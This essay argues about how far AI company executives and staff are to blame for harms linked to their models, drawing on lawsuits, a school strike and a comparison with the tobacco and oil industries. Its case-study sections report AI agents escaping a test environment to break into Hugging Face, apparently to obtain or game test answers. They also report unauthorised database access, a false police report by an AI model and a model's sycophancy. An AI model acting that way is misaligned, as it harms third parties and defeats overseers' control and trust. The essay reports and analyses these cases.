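Employees did read the messages in a later case. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had banned the killer's account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed the account and some wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI said the messages had not shown a credible and imminent risk. The leaders knew about the messages and controlled the decision, while the employees who argued for telling the police used the influence they had. The leaders' best defence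 is that many people write about violence and very few of them commit it, so a low threshold for reporting would send police to many innocent people's homes. The strength of that defence depends on what the messages said.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) links both Adam Raine and the Tumbler Ridge killer to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. It quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update from late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died, not the version he used.

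### The break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. This is the best documented of the AI harms, since OpenAI accepts that it happened, and so far the least serious, since it injured nobody.

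People still dispute why the attack happened and how unusual it was. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. California says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told the public about only 27. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesman answered that California was singling the company out over a problem every major lab had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

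That answer is partly true. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. But a company is not excused for its product's failures because its rivals' products fail too.

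In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running the agents itself, and no customer misused a model. That makes OpenAI more like a zoo whose tiger escapes than a gunmaker whose customer commits murder. If there was a wrong, OpenAI was the principal wrongdoer. Within the company, the most blame would fall on the people who designed the test environment, those responsible for monitoring it, and any managers who went ahead knowing of earlier escapes. A salesman who had never heard of the test would bear no blame.

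### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the data company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September report in Outlook India.

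Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The deaths are certain, but it is unclear whether Claude contributed to them. If an old database listed the school as a military building, an analyst working without AI could have made the same mistake. But that analyst could not have worked through a thousand targets in a day, and human review is a weaker safeguard when there are so many to approve.

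Anthropic was an arms supplier in this case, not just comparable to one, because it was supplying a military that reportedly used its model to help choose what to bomb. The test of knowledge and control that courts applied to sellers of poison gas therefore applies directly to its staff.

Anthropic's leaders knew in general terms what the military was using Claude for. Two days before the war, Amodei wrote in a public statement that the uses included intelligence analysis and operational planning. The leaders also had some control, because they could set terms. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the day before the war began, the government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products. Neither restriction would have prevented a strike that a human approved.

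But knowing that an army will drop bombs is different from knowing that it will hit a school. Frans van Anraat kept selling to Iraq after it had gassed Halabja, whereas a country's own armed forces are usually a lawful customer, and bombing a school by mistake is not the same crime as bombing it on purpose. On the public evidence, nobody at Anthropic was an accomplice to a war crime. It is harder to say whether Amodei was to blame for not knowing. By June, military secrecy may have made his ignorance unavoidable. But before signing the contract, a supplier can ask the customer to report any serious failure that involves its product, and managers who never asked would be partly to blame for their ignorance.

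An American court may never examine any of this. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had made the ship's air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, reasoning that the law does not let people sue over combat decisions, even mistaken ones. Apparently nobody has sued an AI company over Minab, and this precedent is enough to explain why, whoever was at fault.

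### Who are the defendants?

The table covers the main lawsuits over injuries and danger to the public. Everything in the harm and fault columns is an allegation.

| Suit | Companies sued | Individuals sued | Harm alleged | Fault alleged | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (October 2024) | Character Technologies, Google, Alphabet | Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founders | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Mainly strict liability and negligence | Parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
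| *Raine v. OpenAI* (August 2025) | OpenAI companies | Sam Altman, chief executive; unnamed employees and investors | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Strict liability and negligence, later intentional misconduct | No verdict reported |
| Florida (June 2026) | Five OpenAI companies | Altman | Suicides, shootings, addiction, cognitive decline, misuse of children's data | Strict liability up to gross negligence; fraud by the company only | Pending |
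| Eight other states (October 2026) | OpenAI | None reported | Self-harm, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice | Wilful and reckless conduct | Pending |
| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits (November 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI companies | None | Break-ins; forecast loss of control | Unlawful business practices, with no need to prove intent | Pending |
| California (November 2026) | OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group | None | Break-ins, deception, danger to the public | Knowing conduct | Pending |

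*Garcia* got furthest before it was settled. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including one that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed chatbots at Google before they left to start the company, and Google supplied it with computing power. American law usually protects suppliers of ordinary goods, but these ties made Google look much less like one. Because of the settlement, no jury will decide whether anyone was at fault.

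The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and each sued in its own courts. They say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes the phrase "Willful, Dangerous, Reckless, and Unlawful Conduct", which covers most degrees of fault. The states also complain about hacking by AI agents, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values.

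The nonprofits go further and ask a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying any new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. These include deploying systems that hack other people's computers, which has happened, and developing superintelligence, whose harms are forecasts. Because the nonprofits want a court order rather than damages, they don't have to show that any particular person caused an injury. They do have to show that they lost money or property themselves, and they say they had to divert resources from other work.

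Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. An executive could therefore face complaints of too little caution from some plaintiffs and too much from others.

### What Florida says Altman did

In American law, a chief executive is liable for the company wrongs he took part in, but not for others merely because he runs the company. The Florida Attorney General therefore alleges that Altman personally chose which features went into ChatGPT and pushed GPT-4o out too early. Florida says that in early 2024 OpenAI learned Google was about to release a new model, moved its own launch to the day before, and spent a week on testing that should have taken months. It also says Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time.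 One employee later said, "We basically failed at the process."

If this is true, Altman was reckless, because the people responsible for finding dangers told him they had not finished looking. But Florida has to connect the rush to the deaths. The preparedness team, which said its testing had been "squeezed", looks for catastrophic risks. Another month spent checking whether GPT-4o could help make a weapon might not have revealed that it would encourage a lonely teenager. Carelessness about a forecast harm does not prove carelessness about a different harm that did occur. Florida's claim that staff also wanted time to test for harm to users is more relevant, and a court would need to hear it from those staff. Much of the account of Altman's character comes from a single *New Yorker* article, though it draws on interviews with more than a hundred people.

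Nine of Florida's ten counts are against both OpenAI and Altman. The exception is fraud, which is surprising because several pages of the complaint are about people who call him a liar. The fraud count concerns OpenAI's advertising to parents, and to win it against Altman, the state would probably have to show what he himself believed about teenagers' safety. Prosecutors had the same difficulty with the tobacco executives who testified about nicotine. Florida does accuse Altman of deception under a consumer protection statute, which is easier to prove. Under that statute, a "willful" violation includes one that the defendant should have known about, so "willful" can cover what the Model Penal Code would call negligence.

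Florida also says that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters, but none of the ten counts is for aiding and abetting.

### Where are the engineers, lawyers and lobbyists?

None of the suits in the table names an engineer, researcher, lawyer or lobbyist who was only an employee. *Raine* comes closest, because Adam's parents sued up to ten "John Doe" employees, whom they describe as executives, managers and engineers involved in rushing out GPT-4o. California lawyers often include such placeholders so they can add names later, but many never do.

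Some founders who are defendants were also researchers. Shazeer and De Freitas helped design the technology behind Character.AI, so Garcia could accuse them of making the product as well as running the company. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a defendant with Amodei in *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, in which authors allege that the company infringed the copyright in nearly 500 works. In an earlier case, Judge William Alsup found in 2025 that Mann had downloaded millions of pirated books. Copying a book without permission can be unlawful whatever the copier's rank, and records showed who had done it. The technical men at IG Farben fared badly for the same reason, but it is much harder to identify which engineer made a chatbot too agreeable.

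In Florida's complaint, the researchers are witnesses. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the board that Altman had misled people about safety procedures. Jan Leike, who led a safety team, wrote to the board that safety was coming third, after products and research. The company's top lawyer also helps Florida's case. In 2023 Altman allegedly said he had legal advice that a new model did not need a safety review, and the lawyer replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". He was contradicting Altman's reason for not reviewing the model, unlike the tobacco lawyers in Judge Kessler's ruling, who helped to hide the dangers of smoking.

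Florida also portrays two other people unfavorably in its complaint but did not sue them. One is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who allegedly proposed playing world powers off against each other, perhaps in a bidding war. The other is Chris Lehane, who managed communications for Altman when the board briefly fired him in 2023.

Plaintiffs have practical reasons to leave employees out. OpenAI can pay far more than any engineer, and a researcher is unlikely to help people who are suing her. Emil Sehm, the bookkeeper in the Zyklon B trial, was similarly more useful to the prosecution as a witness than as a defendant. So the researchers' absence from these lists of defendants doesn't mean they are blameless. Sutskever and Leike helped build OpenAI's models before they objected to how Altman was running the company. Lepora and Goodin would count that work as a contribution, though the two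 researchers' objections reduce their blame.

Amodei's role differs between the complaints. Florida's complaint describes him as a worried OpenAI researcher who gave Altman a list of safety demands before Microsoft invested in 2019. The nonprofits' suit accuses the company he runs, among others, of endangering everyone, and uses his own warnings as evidence against it.

### Do plaintiffs treat AI founders differently from tobacco executives?

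Some AI lawsuits name an executive as a defendant, whereas the federal government named none in its racketeering case against the cigarette companies, although it could have. Florida sued Altman less than four years after ChatGPT came out, and private plaintiffs often name him too. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), for example, he is the only individual defendant. But California and the nonprofits sued only organisations.

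One reason for the difference is that an AI founder's decisions are easier to identify. The cigarette companies deceived the public for half a century under a succession of company presidents, whereas Altman has led OpenAI since ChatGPT launched, and former colleagues have publicly described what he did. A less admirable reason is that a famous defendant attracts attention.

Naming a founder can also make an order more effective. In September, Florida asked the court to stop both OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. An order against OpenAI alone would not stop Altman from leaving to start another lab. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards.

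So far, though, the founders have fared no worse than the tobacco executives. No court appears to have held a founder liable for an injury caused by an AI model. Florida has widened its investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The tobacco investigation ended without charges against the executives who had testified, but prosecutors may find it easier to prove what OpenAI's leaders believed than what the tobacco executives did. At the trial of Elon Musk's suit against the company in May 2026, Brockman had to read parts of his diary to the jury.

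## Does it matter that AI staff disagree about the danger and that their companies warn of it?

Disagreement about the danger can excuse an AI employee who has fairly considered the arguments and sincerely believes her work does no harm, but an employee who thinks the danger is real and builds the models anyway needs a justification rather than an excuse. By warning the public, AI companies avoid concealment, the tobacco industry's worst fault, but they also make it hard for anyone who works for them to plead ignorance.

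### Is working at an AI lab worse than working for a tobacco company?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose leaders think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, urged people who fear AI to say so loudly and often. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied on the forum LessWrong that this was not enough. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people* (2025), he called on others to denounce and ostracise everyone who works in the AI industry, including safety staff, and to offer them redemption once they quit and blow the whistle.

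Drake Thomas, who works on making models more capable at Anthropic, disagreed. He thought working at an AI lab required less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even though AI could do far more damage. He said most lab staff are somewhere between ordinary people with a vague story about doing good and deeply principled people doing their best. In his view, taking the job does not usually violate their principles, because they do not believe it harms the world. He would rather blame people for particular acts, such as breaking a commitment or making a cowardly statement to stay in favour.

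This is a reasonable argument about character, which depends largely on what a person believes and wants. But it does not apply to Thomas himself. He thinks his work reduces the risk of human extinction on balance, but he puts the chance that it is a "horrible mistake" at about 25 percent. He is therefore aware of the danger and is gambling on other people's behalf, so he has to show that the gamble is a good one for them. A surgeon may perform an operation with a one-in-four chance of doing great harm, but she asks the patient first, and nobody has asked the people whom Thomas's work might endanger. He does deserve credit for publishing the figure.

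Miller answered that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, whereas superintelligent AI could kill about 8 billion. He suspected that lab staff feel morally superior to tobacco workers mainly because society has spent decades stigmatising tobacco. He also said clever people in AI could not claim ignorance of the danger, since most had heard the arguments and their chief executives had acknowledged it.

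Miller's numbers are not conclusive, because the 8 million deaths happen every year and the 8 billion may never happen. Thomas replied that it makes no sense to judge people by a calculation whose premises they reject. He said that the people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century were not unusually evil. He is right about character, but people should still check their beliefs more carefully when the possible harm is larger. For example, a builder who is fairly sure that a wall is safe to knock down should check again if there is a nursery behind it.

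AI staff may well feel comfortable because their work carries less stigma than tobacco work, but that difference also weakens Miller's comparison. Someone who joins a cigarette company today ignores settled science and the disapproval of most people she knows, which probably reveals more about her character than joining an AI lab would. A fairer comparison is with a chemist who joined a cigarette company in 1953, when the evidence was alarming but scientists had not yet reached a consensus.

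### Does ignorance excuse people who seek power?

Another participant objected that people are responsible for some consequences they did not expect. If you work hard to elect a politician who turns out to be corrupt, or work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam, you should help repair the harm. Sellers and employers can also be liable for harm they did not know they were causing. These examples establish a duty to repair harm, but not blame. The learner driver in *Nettleship v Weston* likewise had to pay although she had done her best.

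Thomas then conceded that one could accuse lab staff of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and said this was plausibly the main moral failing of many of them. But he thought most people would fail in the same way. His opponent replied that most people don't, because they do not work at AI labs or hold comparable power over others, and that people who are clever enough to find ways to gain power, and who seek it, have a responsibility to use it well.

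Thomas is right that a common failing does not make someone a monster, but it does not lower the standard a job demands either. Most people would make poor lifeguards, and we still blame a lifeguard who has not learned to resuscitate a child. The argument from power is strongest against founders and senior researchers. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Fortune (2025). He added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people making such decisions. Someone with that much unelected power over strangers has a strong duty to find out what his work might do to them. An engineer who keeps the computing cluster running probably took the job for the salary, and the argument applies to him much less.

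Several people on the forum also objected to Miller's language. One said it was fair to tell a researcher that her work was evil but not that she was, because calling her evil ends the conversation and makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually. Another worried about ostracising someone and then turning out to be wrong. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who said he worked there because he took the risk seriously, found the thread's Nazi comparisons abhorrent and doubted that stigma would work. Miller replied that a decade of polite conversation had not worked either. He may be right, but that is a reason to think stigma would be useful. Whether its targets deserve it is a separate question, since shaming can succeed against people who have done nothing wrong and it can be unwise to express blame even when people deserve it.

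### When is ignorance culpable?

The philosopher Gideon Rosen would excuse many more people than Miller would. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), he argues roughly as follows.

1. If a person does wrong because she does not know that she is doing wrong, she is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for not knowing.
2. She is to blame for not knowing only if she earlier did something blameworthy, such as failing to ask a question she ought to have asked.
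3. That earlier failure is itself blameworthy only if she knew it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing that.
4. The chain of blame must therefore start with a moment when she knew she was doing wrong and did it anyway.

Such moments are hard to identify, even in one's own past, so Rosen concludes that we should rarely be confident that anyone is to blame. He gives the example of an ancient Hittite lord who buys and sells slaves in a society where nobody questions slavery. The lord does a terrible thing, but Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame him for not seeing that it was wrong.

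William FitzPatrick replied in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) that the chain can start with a vice, such as arrogance, laziness or dismissiveness, even if the person didn't notice it at the time. She is to blame for her ignorance if such a vice kept her from correcting it and we could reasonably have expected her to do so, given her abilities and opportunities. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his treatment of poor tenants is simply good business.

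Suppose an engineer joined an AI lab in 2024. She decided that warnings about AI were science fiction, muted the colleagues who posted about them, and has not read a warning since. Rosen would be inclined to excuse her, because she probably didn't know she was doing wrong when she muted her colleagues. FitzPatrick would blame her, because she had the training to understand the warnings and plenty of chances to read them, and only her dismissiveness stopped her.

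FitzPatrick has the better account of this case. Rosen's argument would also excuse any tobacco executive who had convinced himself that the research was wrong, and it is hard to accept a theory that so readily excuses people who deceive themselves. But FitzPatrick's test gives less reason to blame AI staff than tobacco executives. An executive who inquired honestly by the late 1960s would have learned that smoking kills, while an engineer who inquires honestly about AI finds that experts disagree, and she may still be optimistic. She will also have learned that many well-informed people, including some of her colleagues, think the danger is serious, so it is easier to blame her for being certain that AI is safe than for hoping that it is.

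Some of the disagreement is about values rather than facts. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, posted a rough estimate that about half the people alive today will die within thirty years anyway. Someone who cared only about people now living, and expected AI to stop ageing, might therefore accept a high risk of extinction to get AI sooner. Habryka rejects that view because he thinks future generations matter. Miller answered that anyone who wants longer lives could spend the money on longevity research, which he estimates gets less than $10 billion a year, compared with roughly $200 billion for AI. Two engineers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to build the model. Learning more facts would not change either one's mind, so neither could use ignorance of the facts as an excuse.

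### What do AI staff already know?

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, used to think that talk of an ethics crisis in computing was overblown. In 2019 he argued that if people disliked the business of surveillance, the remedy was legislation rather than outrage. *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* still supports legislation but also considers whether it is ethical to work for a large technology company. Vardi starts from the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, under which members should consistently support the public good. He says most people would agree that working for a tobacco company fails that standard, but his answer for technology companies is "It depends."

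Vardi's main example is Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick. According to *Wired*, the company skirted regulations and dismissed safety problems during that time. Vardi is sure that many employees did not know about this, but others did and stayed. The public learned much more in 2022, when a whistleblower leaked over 124,000 company files. Vardi cites the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something he is paid not to understand, and concludes that technology workers mostly avoid asking themselves hard questions.

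Sinclair's remark is a good reason to distrust the average opinion inside AI labs. People who think the work is too dangerous tend not to apply, or they leave, and those who stay have salaries and shares to protect. But a well-paid person can still be right, and Vardi gives no evidence about how many workers avoid the question. His complaints are mostly about the technology industry's business models and social effects, so they do not show that AI staff ignore the risk of catastrophe.

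On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, wrote that there was "a real risk" of AI's abilities outrunning people's capacity to understand or control it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the letter and counts the signatories by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026). About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, and people may have declined to sign for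 many reasons besides disagreeing.

Those who signed cannot later say that the danger never occurred to them. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave on their own. Another, Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wished they were harder. Lepora and Goodin would say that this lowers Penington's shared purpose, as it did for the historian who testified for the tobacco companies while hoping they would lose. It doesn't reduce the contribution of any improvement that Penington finds.

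Soares thought the letter was too mild. Mowshowitz quotes his complaint that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. Soares said the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in that way. His figures leave out researchers who think the danger is negligible, and people would lose far less from closing a bridge than from giving up the medical advances that many AI staff expect. But Soares is right that the dispute does not excuse someone who believes the chance is 5 percent. Her own estimate is high enough that she owes an explanation.

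### How do AI companies' warnings differ from the tobacco industry's denials?

In a November 2025 interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei why he talked so much about what could go wrong. Amodei replied that otherwise AI companies could end up like cigarette or opioid companies, which knew there were dangers but neither talked about them nor prevented them. By that comparison, a company has to both talk about the dangers and prevent them to be better than Philip Morris.

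On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

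Altman and Brockman now say there is a condition under which they would not build superintelligence, so others can hold them to it. Seven tobacco executives, by contrast, told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Altman and Brockman's position also differs from OpenAI's in 2023. In its statement on governing superintelligence that year, OpenAI justified building the technology despite the risks on the grounds that AI would make the world much better and that stopping it would itself be risky and difficult.

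In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work in AI at all. He answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can reduce it by setting standards that competitors feel pressure to match. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

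Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, and that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. If it takes six more generations of models to reach a critical level of ability, as he supposes it might, the waits would add only twelve weeks in total.

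Both companies have slowed down alone, which weakens the usual defence of such small steps, that a company that slows down alone will fall behind. In September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a while, and it says this set it back against its competitors. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8 percent on the morning it announced its delay, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, citing Reuters. One morning's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that investors punish caution. Neither example shows that a lab could sustain a year-long stop, but both show that its leaders have some control. Landymore (2026) makes the same point about Altman with the joke "If only there was someone who could do something about it," in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

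### Do the warnings serve the industry?

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decision-making, thinks the warnings are a tactic. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies avoid regulation by talking about future harm, much as tobacco companies avoided it by asking for more research into present harm. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating a law on AI and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. Executives then began warning that AI could wipe out civilisation. He argues that the warnings made present harms look small and made the companies look like the only people able to control the technology. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

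The timing fits his theory, but it fits other explanations too. ChatGPT had just appeared, and researchers with no AI product to sell were also alarmed. Kayser-Bril emphasizes that executives such as Elon Musk signed a March 2023 letter calling for a pause on training new models, then ignored it. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but Altman and Amodei did not sign the letter. The theory also doesn't explain later events well. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for embedded inspectors and legal speed limits, as Amodei does, or to supply the quotations that nonprofits now use in their lawsuit to freeze development.

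Some in Silicon Valley similarly accuse Amodei of exaggerating the danger to promote his company. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said that people could already verify some of his claims and that the rest would depend on the future. That is fair, but it means nobody can yet check the most frightening claims.

If the cynics are right and an executive does not believe his own warnings of extinction, he is less reckless than he appears, because he does not think he is risking it. But he is deceiving legislators about a matter of enormous importance in order to sell software. If he does believe the warnings, he is honest, but he still has to justify what he is building. Even if he also profits from the warnings, that is no reason to think them false.

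### Does a warning reduce blame or prove it?

A true warning reduces blame when it lets other people protect themselves. An honest warning about AI is less useful for this than one about cigarettes would have been, because nobody can avoid a catastrophe just by giving up the product. As with climate change, people depend on their governments for protection, so the warning is most useful if legislators hear it and can respond.

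So it matters what else the speaker tells legislators. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, which campaigns against state AI laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, praised some of the ideas in the company's April 2026 policy paper but also pointed to this lobbying. Even if Brockman would prefer a national law, someone who warns of a danger while paying to delay the only laws on the way to address it should get less credit for the warning.

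A company might also defend itself by saying that its warnings meant everybody knew the risks. Cigarette companies have used this argument against smokers who fell ill, with some success. It has some force against an adult who read the warning and chose to smoke, but none against a baby harmed by her smoking, or against people who could be harmed by AI they never chose to use.

An executive's public warning can be used against him as evidence that he knew of the danger. He cannot claim that he failed to notice it, so his conduct looks closer to recklessness than to negligence. But under the Model Penal Code he is reckless only if the risk was also unjustifiable, and he and his critics disagree about whether it was. Amodei's argument about careful companies is meant to show that taking the risk is justified.

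Vague warnings also prove less than specific ones. A company can say that AI could one day be catastrophic without knowing that a particular model will help someone attack a hospital. OpenAI came closer to a specific warning in September 2026, when it published a blog post about using AI to build better AI and admitted that there were things it did "not yet know how to safely" do, according to Fortune (2026). But the post carried the company's name rather than any person's, so a court that followed the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in the tobacco case would still have to ask which people at OpenAI believed it.

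Executives can't reduce their blame by keeping quiet about a risk. Imagine two chief executives who both think their next model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and who both release it, but only one has told the public. They are equally reckless because they were equally aware of the risk. The silent one is more to blame because he also deceived everyone who might have stopped him, although a prosecutor would find it easier to prove what the honest one knew.

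The warnings change the position of junior staff, who may learn about the danger from them. A junior engineer at a cigarette company in 1960 could have believed her employer's public denials. At Anthropic, a junior engineer can read on the chief executive's website that AI brings serious risks and that he once wondered whether to work in the field. She therefore has less excuse for not asking what her work contributes. Unlike the cigarette engineer, she can also decide whether to take the job knowing what her employer thinks AI might do.

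## Can people be blamed for a harm that is still only a forecast?

People can deserve blame for a harm that is still only a forecast, because it is wrong to put others in serious danger without a good enough reason, even if no one is hurt. How much blame they deserve depends on what the evidence showed when they acted. Judges are more reluctant to rely on forecasts and usually require an injury before they award damages, though in some American states a person can go to prison for risking a catastrophe that never happened.

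### What did people know when they acted?

| People | What they could know about the harm at the time |
|---|---|
| Cigarette executives after 1964 | Scientists agreed that smoking caused lung cancer, and epidemiologists were counting the deaths |
| Arms makers | Weapons are meant to injure people, so the doubt is about who will use them, on whom and whether lawfully |
| Oil company scientists and managers, 1977 to 1985 | Company models predicted serious warming, but nobody had yet detected warming caused by humans |
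| AI lab staff in 2026 | AI agents have broken into computers and families have linked deaths to chatbots, but catastrophe is a forecast on which experts disagree widely |

Oil is therefore the closest precedent for the gravest harms people fear from AI. Regunberg, Braman and Arkush (2025), in *Causing or Risking Climate Catastrophe*, trace the warnings to 1959, when oil executives heard that carbon dioxide could melt the icecaps and "submerge New York". In 1969 a report for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide would reach 370 parts per million by 2000 and that the world would be half a degree Celsius warmer. Both figures were almost exactly right. By 1980, the companies themselves were calling the harm they expected "catastrophic".

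Approving a new oilfield became harder to excuse as climate forecasts improved. A manager who did so in 1960 might have heard one alarming speech, but by 1982 a manager at Exxon could have asked the company's own climate modellers. By the time Lee Raymond dismissed climate projections as speculation in 1999, the UN's climate panel had detected the warming.

In one respect, AI staff have a better excuse than Exxon's managers did, because it is more reasonable to doubt the forecast of harm. Exxon's forecasts relied on how much heat carbon dioxide traps, which physicists had measured. Nobody has a comparable law connecting a model's abilities with the chance that people will lose control of it. But the planet warms gradually, which gives people time to change course, while some feared AI catastrophes would leave no second chance. Waiting for the forecast to come true is therefore much more dangerous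 with AI.

### Were Exxon's staff to blame before the forecasts came true?

Suppose that in 1982 an oil manager reads a forecast of dangerous warming and pays for advertisements that cast doubt on it. In one case, the planet then warms as predicted. In another, some property of clouds that he knew nothing about cancels most of the warming, and nobody is hurt. Is he more to blame if the planet warms as predicted?

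According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), most people believe it is fair to judge people only for what they control, but they also blame a murderer more than a man who fired the same shot and missed because his target tripped. Philosophers call this conflict the problem of moral luck, a name that comes from two 1970s essays by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Nagel thought that, in a sense, it had no solution.

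Michael Zimmerman's solution works well for the oil manager. It uses the distinction between the scope and the degree of blame that Collins and de Haan also draw. If the planet warms, the scope of the manager's blame grows to include some of the damage. But he is to blame to the same degree whether or not it warms, since he did the same thing with the same knowledge. So Exxon staff who misled the public about the forecasts were already to blame in the 1980s and 1990s. The warming that followed added to what they were to blame for, but it did not make their conduct worse. Likewise, an AI executive who takes an unjustified risk of catastrophe is to blame now, and will still be to blame if no catastrophe follows.

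Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery suggest that most people who compare two stories that differ only in their outcome find both characters equally blameworthy. Participants who read only one story were harsher if it ended badly, almost entirely because they assumed that the character had been more negligent.

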